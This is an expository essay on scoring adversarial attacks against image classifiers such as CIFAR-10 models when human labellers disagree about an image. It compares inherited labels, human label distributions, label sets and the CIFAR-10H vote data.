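# Judging adversarial examples when people disagree about the image

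## What an attack is supposed to leave unchanged

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", and returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier returns a wrong class, while a person would still see what was there before. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still classifies correctly under attack.

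In most of the research, a model's answer counts as wrong if it differs from one stored label, which the makers of the dataset attached to the picture before anybody altered it. The picture before the change is the clean image, the picture after it is the attacked image, and the stored label, when applied to the attacked image, is the inherited label. Relying on the inherited label is safe if it was the only defensible answer for the clean image and is still correct for the attacked one. An attacked image whose inherited label is still correct by human judgment is a valid attack image. Neither condition is a concern for a sharp photograph of a single frog, but either may fail for a blurry thumbnail of something with four legs.

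### How AutoAttack scores a classifier

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Its test set has 1,000 pictures of each class. Each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, and under the customary budget of 8/255, an attack may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. But a picture has 3,072 of these numbers, and the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each one.

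Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the rule down formally. Let $x$ be a clean image that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, let $g_k$ be its score for class $k$, and let $\epsilon$ be the budget. With a per-pixel budget, another image $z$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i |z_i - x_i| \leq \epsilon.$$

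The only human judgment in the rule is $c$, and $c$ belongs to $x$. Nothing in it refers to what people see in $z$.

AutoAttack, the test suite from the same paper, searches for such a $z$ in four ways. Two of the attacks take small steps that increase a loss function (a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse), and pull the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Each uses a different loss function. A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the classifier's scores. If any of the four finds an adversarial example, the image counts as an error by the classifier, as do the images it got wrong before the attack. One of the strongest classifiers in the 2020 comparison had 89.69% accuracy on clean images. Each attack alone reduced this to between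 59.54% and 66.63%, and the four combined reduced it to 59.53%. So at least one attack succeeded on 3,016 of the 8,969 images that the classifier first got right.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because published defences looked better than they were, as their inventors had tested them with weak attacks. AutoAttack brought the score below the published figure for all but one of 49 classifiers, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. An automatic test that anyone can run was a sensible remedy, but it means that no person looks at the attacked images.

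A small perturbation budget is supposed to ensure that an attack leaves an image's correct label unchanged. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) explain that an adversarial example should be "visually similar" to the original, but defining that precisely would require a formal account of human perception, so earlier work settled for a small distance in pixel values. They acknowledge that images very close in pixel values do look alike. Images that look alike can still have different labels, however. If a clean image is on the border between cat and dog, a very similar image may fall slightly on the other side. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues point out in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) that CIFAR-10 contains a number of images near such boundaries.

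### Attacks without a small budget

Pictures can also look alike when their pixel values are far apart. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees changes a great many pixels. Engstrom and colleagues used this as an attack, trying every combination of 31 rotation angles, up to 30 degrees, with five shifts along each axis, up to three pixels. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier dropped from 93% to 3%. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that changes a picture's colours but keeps its outlines. It shifts hue and saturation uniformly across the picture and leaves the brightness of every pixel unchanged.

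Researchers call attacks such as tilting or recolouring an image unrestricted, because they aren't held to a small limit on pixel changes. A person would usually still give an altered truck its old label, but that is a claim about people that no limit on pixel changes supports.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated pictures from scratch instead of altering a clean image. They trained a generator to draw a requested class, such as a handwritten 7, and searched for drawings that a given classifier misread. These pictures had no original label to inherit, only the requested one, so the researchers showed each picture to five crowd workers, who could choose "N/A" if it belonged to no class, and took the majority vote. In one test, every picture fooled the classifier by construction, so the attack would have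 scored 100% without the workers. Against one well-defended digit classifier, the workers confirmed the requested digit for only 88.8% of the pictures, and for only 57.3% of the supposed 1s. These were easy classes, which Song and colleagues picked partly because workers find digits and faces less ambiguous than CIFAR-10.

Not every attack loses so many pictures when people check them. According to *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), the majority of three workers gave the intended label for 99.2% of 4,800 generated pictures, mostly of scenes. A few pictures with altered style had become unrecognisable.

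*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest whose rules require human agreement. The only classes are bird and bicycle. An attack counts if every judge agrees that the picture unambiguously shows one of them and the classifier confidently returns the other. Pictures that the judges disagree about don't count. This gives a firm verdict on each admitted picture but leaves out every picture that people find hard.

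An attack has to leave people's answer about the image unchanged, and a small pixel budget was always a stand-in for that requirement. The requirement is unclear when people disagree on the answer.

### Why a stored label may be contestable

People call a label doubtful in four different situations, and collecting more votes helps in only some of them. Three of the example pictures below come from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) rechecked its labels.

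One photograph shows an ant and a ladybug, which makes it a multi-label image, meaning an image with more than one correct class. Its stored label is "ant", but "ladybug" is just as true. If a hundred more people each had to name one thing in it, their answers would measure which insect is more noticeable, and both labels would still be correct.

Some ImageNet classes have overlapping names. Beyer and colleagues could find no visible difference between the pictures in "sunglass" and those in "sunglasses", and "laptop" and "notebook" are a similar pair. Collecting more votes on such pictures would at best show which word people prefer.

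Sometimes an image doesn't contain enough information to settle its label, and low resolution adds to the problem in CIFAR-10. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) shows a photograph of people in white coats with the proposed label "physician". They may have some other job that requires a lab coat, and most raters said they were unsure. Additional raters would have no more information. Across 10,668 pairs of an image and a proposed label, with 19 to 33 ratings each, 38.5% never reached a two-thirds majority for yes or for no. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary photographs, because contestants had picked the images as likely to fool a classifier, but it does show that a question can stay open after many votes. More votes do give a better estimate of how opinion is split. Three against two among five people may be an accident, while fifty answers establish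 the proportions fairly well.

ImageNet mistakenly labels a picture of a school bus "passenger car". More votes can settle this kind of case, provided that the voters see the alternative labels. Beyer and colleagues trace such errors to the way ImageNet's makers collected labels. Annotators saw a picture that a web search for one class had returned, and answered only whether that class was present. "Passenger car" is a passable description of a bus until "school bus" is offered as an alternative, so a hundred more votes on the original yes-or-no question might well repeat the mistake.

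### Three ways to record more than one answer

Suppose fifty people each label a thumbnail of a delivery van with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Thirty choose "truck", eighteen choose "automobile" and two choose "ship".

An ordinary dataset would label the van only as "truck". The van's human label distribution, the share of people who choose each class, is 0.60 for truck, 0.36 for automobile, 0.04 for ship and zero for the other seven classes. This makes it a disputed image, meaning one for which a sizeable share of people choose a class other than the most common one.

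A soft label spreads probability over several classes, so that a classifier can learn from the spread or a tester can score against it. If the van's soft label is taken directly from the fifty answers, it has the same numbers as the estimated distribution. But the distribution itself is a fact about people, which fifty answers only estimate, while the soft label is whatever someone stores. Peterson and colleagues collected about fifty answers for each CIFAR-10 test image, and they argue for storing more than the most common class because keeping only that class is right only if every other class has probability zero.

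The label set is the unweighted list of all classes that count as correct. For the van, it would be {truck, automobile} if the judges decide that "ship" was a mistake and "automobile" was not. They can't decide this from the counts alone. In the photograph with the two insects, "ladybug" belongs in the set even if 48 of 50 people say "ant", but "horse" does not belong in the set for a blurry deer even if 18 people misread it as one.

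### Two ways to misjudge an attack

If the classifier returns "truck" for the clean image of the van and "automobile" for the attacked one, AutoAttack counts a success, just as it would if the answer had been "frog". But more than a third of the people who labeled the clean image chose "automobile", so it is a mistake to count this defensible answer as a successful attack.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) guard against this in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. They require that the most common human answer stay the same, that the classifier's answer differ from it, and that people rate the attacked image as hardly more modified than untouched images. Under those three conditions alone, the van would still count, because "automobile" is not the most common answer. So they also assume that the clean image has exactly one correct label, which the classifier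 gets right. Otherwise, they note, an attacker could falsely claim success by pushing the classifier to another valid label. This assumption excludes the van in principle, but someone has to find out which images satisfy it, and AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 normally cover the whole test set.

Robust accuracy counts errors, and an inconsistent answer is not necessarily an error. The flip from "truck" to "automobile" could still be called a defect, since a barely visible change reversed the answer and a user may care about consistency for its own sake. Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example by this kind of reversal, together with visual similarity.

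The other mistake is to blame the classifier for misclassifying an image when the attack has changed what people see in it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a record at the time, and examined the 2,629 attacked test images that it got wrong. One had shown a horse before the attack, but people no longer saw a horse in it, although no pixel value had moved by more than 8. Using answers from three people and the AI model GPT-4, they judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their labels. Some had become "ambiguous", with no clear object left. Others, 39% of the 727, were "deceptive", meaning that the classifier and a majority of the people gave the same supposedly wrong answer, so it seems unreasonable to expect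 a different answer from the classifier.

There were only three judges, all from the research team. Some of the images were presumably hard to make out even before the attack, but that can't fully explain the judges' mistakes, since each judge's accuracy was at least 21 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Disputed images also make it harder to decide whether an attack has changed the correct label. If 26 of 50 people say "cat" and 24 say "dog", an attack that switches two people from "cat" to "dog" changes the most common answer, even though the picture looks the same as before to nearly everyone.

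A theoretical argument suggests that attacks will change people's answers more often as classifiers improve. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) illustrates this using a toy model with two classes. One feature, which represents what people use to judge the image, matches the true class most of the time, say 90%. Many other features are each only weakly predictive. An ordinary classifier combines these weak features, so an attacker can fool it by changing all of them slightly while leaving the feature people use intact. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so the attacker has to alter that feature, which tends to change people's answers too. Real photographs don't divide neatly into strong and weak features, so the argument supports a general tendency but can't predict how often answers will change. It does suggest that the label inherited from the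 original image is least trustworthy for the best classifiers, whose scores people compare most closely.

A changed image can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes "invariance adversarial examples", where a change within a set limit alters the true label but not the classifier's answer. AutoAttack does not look for these, since it searches for changes that alter the answer. If the picture no longer shows a horse and the classifier still returns "horse", that answer is scored as correct because the changed image keeps the original's label.

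## Choosing what counts as the right answer

A tester judges whether a classifier got an attacked image wrong by comparing its answer with a reference. The reference is usually the label inherited from the original image, but it could also be the answer that people give for the attacked image, a list of acceptable classes, or the whole spread of human answers. When people disagree about the image, the choice of reference can decide whether the attack counts as a success.

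### Three definitions of a successful attack

Researchers were using several definitions side by side when Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them by what each one compares the classifier's answer with. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for the clean image $x$, let $z$ be an attacked image within the budget, and let $c$ be a function that returns the true label of any image. For now, suppose that every image has exactly one true label. The attack succeeds under

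- the *prediction change* definition if $f(z) \neq f(x)$,
- the *corrupted instance* definition if $f(z) \neq c(x)$,
- the *error region* definition if $f(z) \neq c(z)$.

A classifier's error region is the set of images it gets wrong, and the attacker tries to alter an image so that it falls in this region. AutoAttack uses the corrupted-instance definition, with the stored label as $c(x)$.

Each definition yields an adversarial risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn clean image has at least one successful attack within the budget $r$. For the error region, this is

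$$\text{Risk}_r(f) = \Pr_x\left[\text{some } z \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(z) \neq c(z)\right].$$

Robust accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance risk, or would be if AutoAttack never missed an attack that exists.

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every clean image and no change within the budget alters the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption "truth proximity", and it is still common. For example, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the same three definitions, gives each image a single true label, and assumes that small changes almost always preserve it.

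Without truth proximity, the definitions come apart. Suppose the clean image shows a cat and the classifier says so.

| True label after the attack | Classifier's answer after the attack | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | success | success | success |
| dog | dog | success | success | no success |
| dog | cat | no success | no success | success |

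Even a perfect classifier can look vulnerable under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. If a small change really turns an image of a cat into an image of a dog, the classifier has to change its answer to stay right, but a tester using either definition counts the new answer as a failure. Under the error-region definition, the classifier's risk is correctly zero.

Another weakness of the prediction-change definition is that it ignores whether the prediction is correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything never changes its answer, so no attack on it can succeed under this definition. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that such a classifier's accuracy may be as low as one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

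Using the old label can also make a classifier look too strong. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of input, a row of on-off switches. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" whenever three particular switches are on, but the classifier has learned to require twenty, including those three. It is wrong about one input in eight. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, an attacker who wants to succeed on every input must be able to flip twenty switches. Under the error-region definition four are enough. Turning on the three that matter makes the true answer "yes", while the classifier nearly always keeps saying "no". (The fourth flip is for the rare case where all twenty would end up on.)

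Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition. They accept that a tester may not know $c(z)$ and may have to use one of the other definitions as an approximation, but they want to keep the definition separate from the method of estimating it.

### Asking people about the attacked image

The error-region definition requires a true label for a picture that didn't exist until the attacker made it. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, take it from a "base classifier" $g$, which for photographs is human vision. An attacked image within the budget counts as a success only if

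$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(z) = g(x), \qquad f(z) \neq g(x).$$

An attack succeeds only if the classifier agrees with people about the clean image, people give the attacked image the same label, and the classifier gives it a different one. If the classifier was already wrong about the clean image, that is an ordinary error and doesn't count as a successful attack.

Suggala and colleagues dispute the claim that a classifier can't be both accurate and robust. Suppose an image of a cat and an image of a dog are within the budget of each other. An accurate classifier has to switch its answer somewhere between them, and a test that requires the answer "cat" throughout the cat's neighbourhood will count the switch as a failure. Suggala and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears under their definition if $g$ always returns the most probable label. A classifier that minimises ordinary errors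 plus adversarial ones, whatever weight the adversarial ones get, then also has the lowest possible ordinary error rate. If $g$ sometimes returns a less probable label, the trade-off returns. They think the condition is reasonable because people usually supply the labels in the first place.

Suggala and colleagues' definition is narrower than the error-region one. If the cat has turned into a dog and the classifier still says "cat", this doesn't count as an attack under their definition, because people changed their answer. Diochnos and colleagues describe the definition as a hybrid in which the classifier's answer must differ from both the old true label and the new one. That description is equivalent to the definition with two classes, the case Suggala and colleagues analyse, but not with ten. If the cat has become a dog and the classifier says "frog", the answer differs from both labels,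 but the definition excludes this case because people's label has changed, so $g(z) = g(x)$ fails.

In all these formulas, $g$ or $c$ returns one class per image. For a disputed image, somebody first has to reduce the split vote to a single class, and the most common answer is the natural choice. The formula then treats a 55% majority the same as a unanimous vote.

### When people see a new class and the classifier does not

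The attack on the switches works because the classifier's answer stays put when it ought to change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same failure in image classifiers with strong defences. Their invariance adversarial examples satisfy

$$f(z) = f(x), \qquad c(z) \neq c(x), \qquad c(z) \neq \bot,$$

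where $z$ is within the budget, the classifier was right about $x$, and $\bot$ is a "garbage class" for pictures that nobody can label. It isn't enough to ruin the picture. People have to see a different class in it.

They tested this on MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which classifiers withstood large changes. For each test digit, a program searched the dataset for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to resemble it. One version of the program could completely rewrite a small number of pixels, and another could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is far smaller, at 8/255, or about 0.03. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

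Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them untouched. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 untouched digits. Rewriting a few pixels, about 26 on average in the successful cases, changed people's answer for 55 of 100 digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of digits and the researcher working by hand on 88%. With a limit of 0.3, these rates fell to 21% and 26%.

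The classifiers often disagreed with people about the altered images. On the images that had changed people's answers at 0.4, an undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, and a defended one called Binary-ABS only 8% of the time. Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy under the same budget when scored against the original labels. Another defence was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it returned the original label 96% of the time but matched people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it matched people on 12%, about the same as guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed agreement with the original labels, even where people no longer gave them. The researchers designed the handmade images to change people's answers, so the 12% doesn't estimate how the classifier would do on attacked images in general.

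Training against larger changes made this failure more common. Even classifiers trained to withstand changes of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on the attacks at 0.3 and above. Ordinary test digits don't reveal the problem, because MNIST's makers centred and straightened them. In such tidy data, a crude feature that people don't use to recognise an 8, like the number of bright pixels, predicts that digit fairly well and survives changes of 0.4.

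It is less certain how far the result applies to colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and note that some defences for that dataset aim to withstand 32/255. Both figures are well above the customary budget of 8/255. The study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives more direct evidence that people's answers can change within that budget. It found 727 images that no longer fitted their labels after changes of 8/255, though the classifier's answer had changed on those images too.

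A smaller budget wouldn't solve the problem either. If the budget is too small, the classifier can still fail on larger changes that people would ignore, and pixel distance can't separate these from changes that matter. Replacing an ImageNet goldfinch with a pineapple can change the pixels by the same total amount as adding noise that hardly anyone would notice. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to build a distance measure that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels as it is to classify the pictures. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

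### Fitting the required robustness to the image

One response is to stop using a single perturbation budget for all images. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, propose that a classifier should keep its answer constant around an image exactly as far as the true answer stays constant.

An example with four points in a plane shows the problem with a fixed radius. On the left, two points of opposite classes lie 0.2 apart, so no classifier can keep its boundary more than 0.1 from both. On the right, the two classes are 1.1 apart. With a fixed radius of 0.1, a classifier passes the test even if its boundary comes as close as 0.1 to a point on the right, where it could have stayed 0.55 away. A larger radius would make the test impossible to pass on the left. In other examples, a radius only slightly too large makes the best robust classifier disagree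 with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

In place of the fixed radius, let $B^*(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ in which the ideal classifier, the one that always returns the most probable label, gives one constant answer. Let $B^f(x)$ be the same for the classifier under test. The classifier fails on an image $x$ with label $y$ if

$$f(x) \neq y \quad \text{or} \quad B^*(x) \not\subseteq B^f(x).$$

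This would give a clear photograph of a frog a large protected region and a photograph on the border between cat and dog almost none. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, from the same year, has a similar aim. It describes the most robust classifier that is still as accurate as the ideal one.

Nobody has the ideal classifier, so Chowdhury and Urner approximate it. They measure the distance from each labelled point to the nearest point with a different label, and require the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within some fraction of that distance. If the fraction is at most one half, the regions for two classes never overlap. They return to the proposal in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022) and again prove that enlarging the training data in this way is safe for one simple method, which copies the label of the nearest training example.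 The proof assumes that every input has only one possible label, so it does not cover disputed images.

For photographs, I would expect the approximation to err on the generous side.

The nearest dog in a dataset may be much farther from a given cat than the nearest picture that people would call a dog. The MNIST attacks produced pictures of this kind that were not in the dataset.

### When more than one answer is right

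A tester can accept a set of labels for an image instead of assuming it has one true label. If $L(x)$ is the set of acceptable classes for the clean image, the attack succeeds when $f(z) \notin L(x)$. The tester may also create a new set $L(z)$ for the attacked image, but this requires more human judgments. Someone has to decide how much support a class needs to enter the set. If the threshold is so low that all ten CIFAR-10 classes qualify, no attack can succeed.

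The full human label distribution avoids that decision. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, compare two ways of using a distribution. Let $p(\cdot|x)$ be the true probabilities of the labels for an image, which human answers can estimate, and let $q(\cdot|z)$ be the probabilities that the classifier gives. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The usual robust error and their replacement, averaged over clean images, are

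$$\max_z \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|z)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_z \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot|z)\,\|\,q(\cdot|z)\big).$$

The usual error compares the classifier's output on the attacked image with the clean image's distribution, so it has the same flaw as the inherited label. If an attack moves opinion from 55–40 to 50–45, it still penalizes a classifier that reproduces the new split exactly. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that the true distribution is not the most robust answer when tested against itself, and they propose a replacement error under which it is the most robust.

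The true distribution $p(\cdot|z)$ is unknown for real attacked images. Pang and colleagues show that if an ordinary distance replaces KL, the two errors differ by at most a constant $C$, which measures how far the true distribution can move within the budget. Once training pushes the usual error below $C$, the classifier's answers change less than the true distribution does, and the replacement error tends to rise. Nobody can calculate $C$ for photographs either. To rank their own classifiers, Pang and colleagues used AutoAttack, which relies on the inherited label.

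### One image under every standard

Suppose 55% of people say a clean image shows a cat, 40% a dog and 5% a deer. The stored label is "cat", and an attack changes the classifier's prediction from "cat" to "dog". *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) measures how doubtful a stored label is by subtracting the label's share from 1 and adding the share of the most popular other class. Here that gives $1 - 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.85$, where 0 means everyone agrees with the label and 1 means another class is just as likely.

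Whether a model's answer counts as wrong depends on the standard used to choose the right answer, and sometimes on whether the attack has changed people's opinions of the image. Suppose 55 of every 100 people label the original image "cat" and 40 label it "dog". If the attack makes 8 of them switch from "cat" to "dog", "dog" leads by 48 to 47.

| Standard | Opinion unchanged | Dog now leads | What the tester must learn about the attacked image, besides the classifier's answer |
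|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | success | success | nothing |
| Inherited label "cat" | success | success | nothing |
| Error region, or people as base classifier | success | no success | the most common human answer |
| Label set {cat, dog} | no success | no success | nothing, or which classes people still accept |
| Full distribution | a distance, no verdict | a distance, no verdict | the share of every class, and the classifier's probabilities |
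| Adapted radius | success if no closer image has another class in the lead | no success | how far the clean image is from the nearest change in the leading answer |

Under the label set, the attacker gets no credit in either case if the judges accept "dog" as a fair reading of the picture. If the classifier had said "deer", the judges would have had to decide whether 5% of people had seen something real or made a mistake.

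Judging classifiers by how closely they match the distribution of human labels can reverse the intuitive ranking. A classifier that gives 45% to cat, 50% to dog and 5% to deer answers "dog", but moving 2.5 points of probability from dog to cat would tie the two, and moving ten would match the human distribution of 55% cat, 40% dog and 5% deer. A classifier that gives 98% to cat and 1% to each of the other classes answers "cat", as most people do, but is 43 points away from the human distribution.

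The inherited label is also partly a matter of chance here. If the dataset's makers had asked one randomly chosen person, the label would have had a 40% chance of being "dog". With that label, the classifier would have been marked wrong before the attack began, even though it gave the most common human answer.

### Keeping or dropping the single label

The most obvious reason to keep the single label is that it saves work. It comes with the dataset and can be used for every classifier and every attack. Human answers about attacked images can't be reused like this, because attacks on different classifiers produce different images. The three judges in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues labelled all 2,629 attacked images and their clean versions, in batches of 100 over several days. They gave 15,774 answers in total, for one classifier under one test suite. Collecting fifty answers per attacked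 image, roughly the number that Peterson and colleagues collected for clean ones, would have required more than 131,000 answers for that classifier alone.

Scoring every classifier against the same labels also makes the scores comparable, but errors in those labels don't necessarily affect all classifiers equally. If stronger classifiers more often force attackers to change what people see, as theory suggests, the inherited labels lower strong classifiers' scores more than weak ones'.

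The third argument, that a fixed label is hard to game, is only partly right. A fixed label stops the inventor of a defence from excusing some failures afterwards as ambiguous. It also exposes a classifier that labels every image "cat", which the prediction-change definition doesn't. But even without cheating, training for the score can produce a classifier that scores well but often disagrees with people. The certified MNIST classifier kept its 87% guarantee on pictures where it agreed with people 12% of the time.

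Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the strongest claim on the other side. They hold that when three people label a truly ambiguous picture "cat" and two label it "dog", the distribution "itself represents the ground truth", and that reducing it to "cat" forces a classifier into false confidence. They trained classifiers on either the full distributions or the most common labels, using 1,103 CIFAR-10 images chosen to cover a range of disagreement. Accuracy was practically the same, at 78.1% and 78.5% respectively, but the classifiers trained on distributions diverged less from human opinion (0.41 versus 0.60).

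The experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that single-label accuracy can miss a real difference between classifiers. It can't show that the distribution of people's labels is the truth, because they used closeness to that distribution as both the training goal and the measure of success. The experiment also involved no attacks. A label distribution reflects real ambiguity, but also slips and differences in what people happen to notice, and a classifier that matched it perfectly would copy all of these.

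Most of the practical arguments for a single label are arguments for fixing the correct answers in advance, which a tester can also do with a set of labels. The tester can draw up the sets once from the clean images, publish them before any attack, and use them for every classifier. In the example, "dog" would then not count as an error, and no one could add "frog" to the list later. However, the sets describe only the clean images, so they don't help when an attack has turned the picture into something else.

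## Measuring how far people disagree about an image

Drawing up a label set or estimating a distribution requires many people's answers about the same image. Peterson and colleagues published such answers for the CIFAR-10 test set as CIFAR-10H, and several later studies of human disagreement start from that collection.

### The making of CIFAR-10H

They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw one picture at a time, surrounded by the ten class names, and clicked on one of them. The order of the names varied from person to person, so a habit of clicking in the same spot would not favour any one class. People were told to answer quickly and accurately, but they had no time limit. Each person labelled 200 pictures, twenty from each class, which took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50.

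Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) describe the procedure more fully in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*. They enlarged the thumbnails to 160 by 160 pixels, which made them easier to look at but added no detail. Before the main task, people practised on three blocks of 20 pictures from CIFAR-10's training set, and anyone who got less than 75% right had to try again. In the main task, an obvious picture followed every twenty ordinary ones, to check that people were paying attention. The researchers discarded the answers of the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. The other 2,557 people gave 511,400 answers, or about 51 per picture (range 47 to 63). At this rate of pay, the answers for one picture cost about 38 cents.

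Two features of the procedure affect what the votes mean. People had no button for "unsure" or "none of these", so someone who couldn't make out a picture still had to choose a class. The practice rounds also favoured people who agreed with the dataset's labels. This presumably put off careless workers, but it may also have nudged people towards CIFAR-10's criteria for classes such as "truck".

### How much people disagreed

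Everyone agreed on about 34% of the pictures. On average, 95% of people gave a picture its stored label, though nobody did for at least one picture. People most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the pictures account for most of the uncertainty.

The simplest measure of dispute over a single picture is its top-class share, the share of votes for the most common answer. This is easy to read but ignores how the remaining votes divide. Entropy takes every class into account. If $p_k$ is the share of votes for class $k$, the entropy is

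$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where classes without votes add nothing. It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, about 2.30, when all ten classes are equally popular.

| How the votes divide | Top-class share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 60%, 36%, 4% (the delivery van) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 60%, then four classes with 10% each | 0.60 | 1.23 |

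Neither number is enough to judge an attack. If the classifier answers "automobile" for the van, the tester needs to know how many people also answered "automobile", and that count can differ completely between two pictures with the same entropy. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the stored label is right. If everyone calls a picture a deer, its entropy is zero even if its label in the dataset is "horse".

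Few pictures have a high entropy. Battleday and colleagues put about 8,800 below 0.64, about 1,000 between 0.64 and 1, and about 200 above 1. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) drew up to 200 pictures from each of ten entropy bands for *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, the revised version of their paper on soft-label training. They got 1,103 pictures instead of 2,000 because many of the bands held fewer than 200.

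### What fifty-one votes can establish

Suppose that 90% of all the people who might have taken part would call a picture a cat. The share in a sample of $n$ voters will typically miss the true share $p$ by about one standard error, which is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a share $p = 0.9$ of people would label an image "cat", the standard error of the measured share is about 4 percentage points with 51 votes and 13 points with five. Five votes can't give a share of exactly 90%. In 59% of such samples, all five people will say "cat", and the image will look undisputed.

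Sampling error does the most harm when two classes have similar shares of the vote. For the picture that 55% of people call a cat, 40% a dog and 5% a deer, "dog" has about a 12% chance of getting more votes than "cat" if 51 people vote, and about a 32% chance if five do. So any standard that depends on the most common human answer is somewhat unreliable for closely disputed pictures, even with as many votes as CIFAR-10H has.

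People may disagree about an image even when the vote on it is unanimous. If one person in a hundred would give a different answer, 51 votes will still be unanimous about 60% of the time.

Small samples also make pictures look less disputed than they are. A true split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33, but the entropy calculated from five votes averages only 0.22. With 51 votes, the average is 0.32. Random errors in the shares mostly cancel out over thousands of pictures, but this bias doesn't. Comparing the average entropy of two collections is therefore misleading if one has far fewer votes per picture.

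### Asking each person for probabilities

A vote records only a person's first choice. If everyone were 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another, everyone would choose the first, and the image would look undisputed. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) uses this example to argue for asking people how sure they are.

They recruited 248 people from the United States through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and showed them 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Of these, 886 had the highest entropy in CIFAR-10H, and nearly all the rest were close to undisputed. Each person named the most probable class and rated its probability from 0 to 100. They could do the same for a second class, and they ticked any classes the picture definitely didn't show. Two classes seemed enough because about 77% of the pictures in CIFAR-10H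 had votes for no more than two.

If someone gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the remaining 10% is split equally among the classes that person hasn't ruled out. The soft label is the mean of these probabilities across everyone who saw the image, about six people on average. Collins and colleagues named the resulting set of labels CIFAR-10S.

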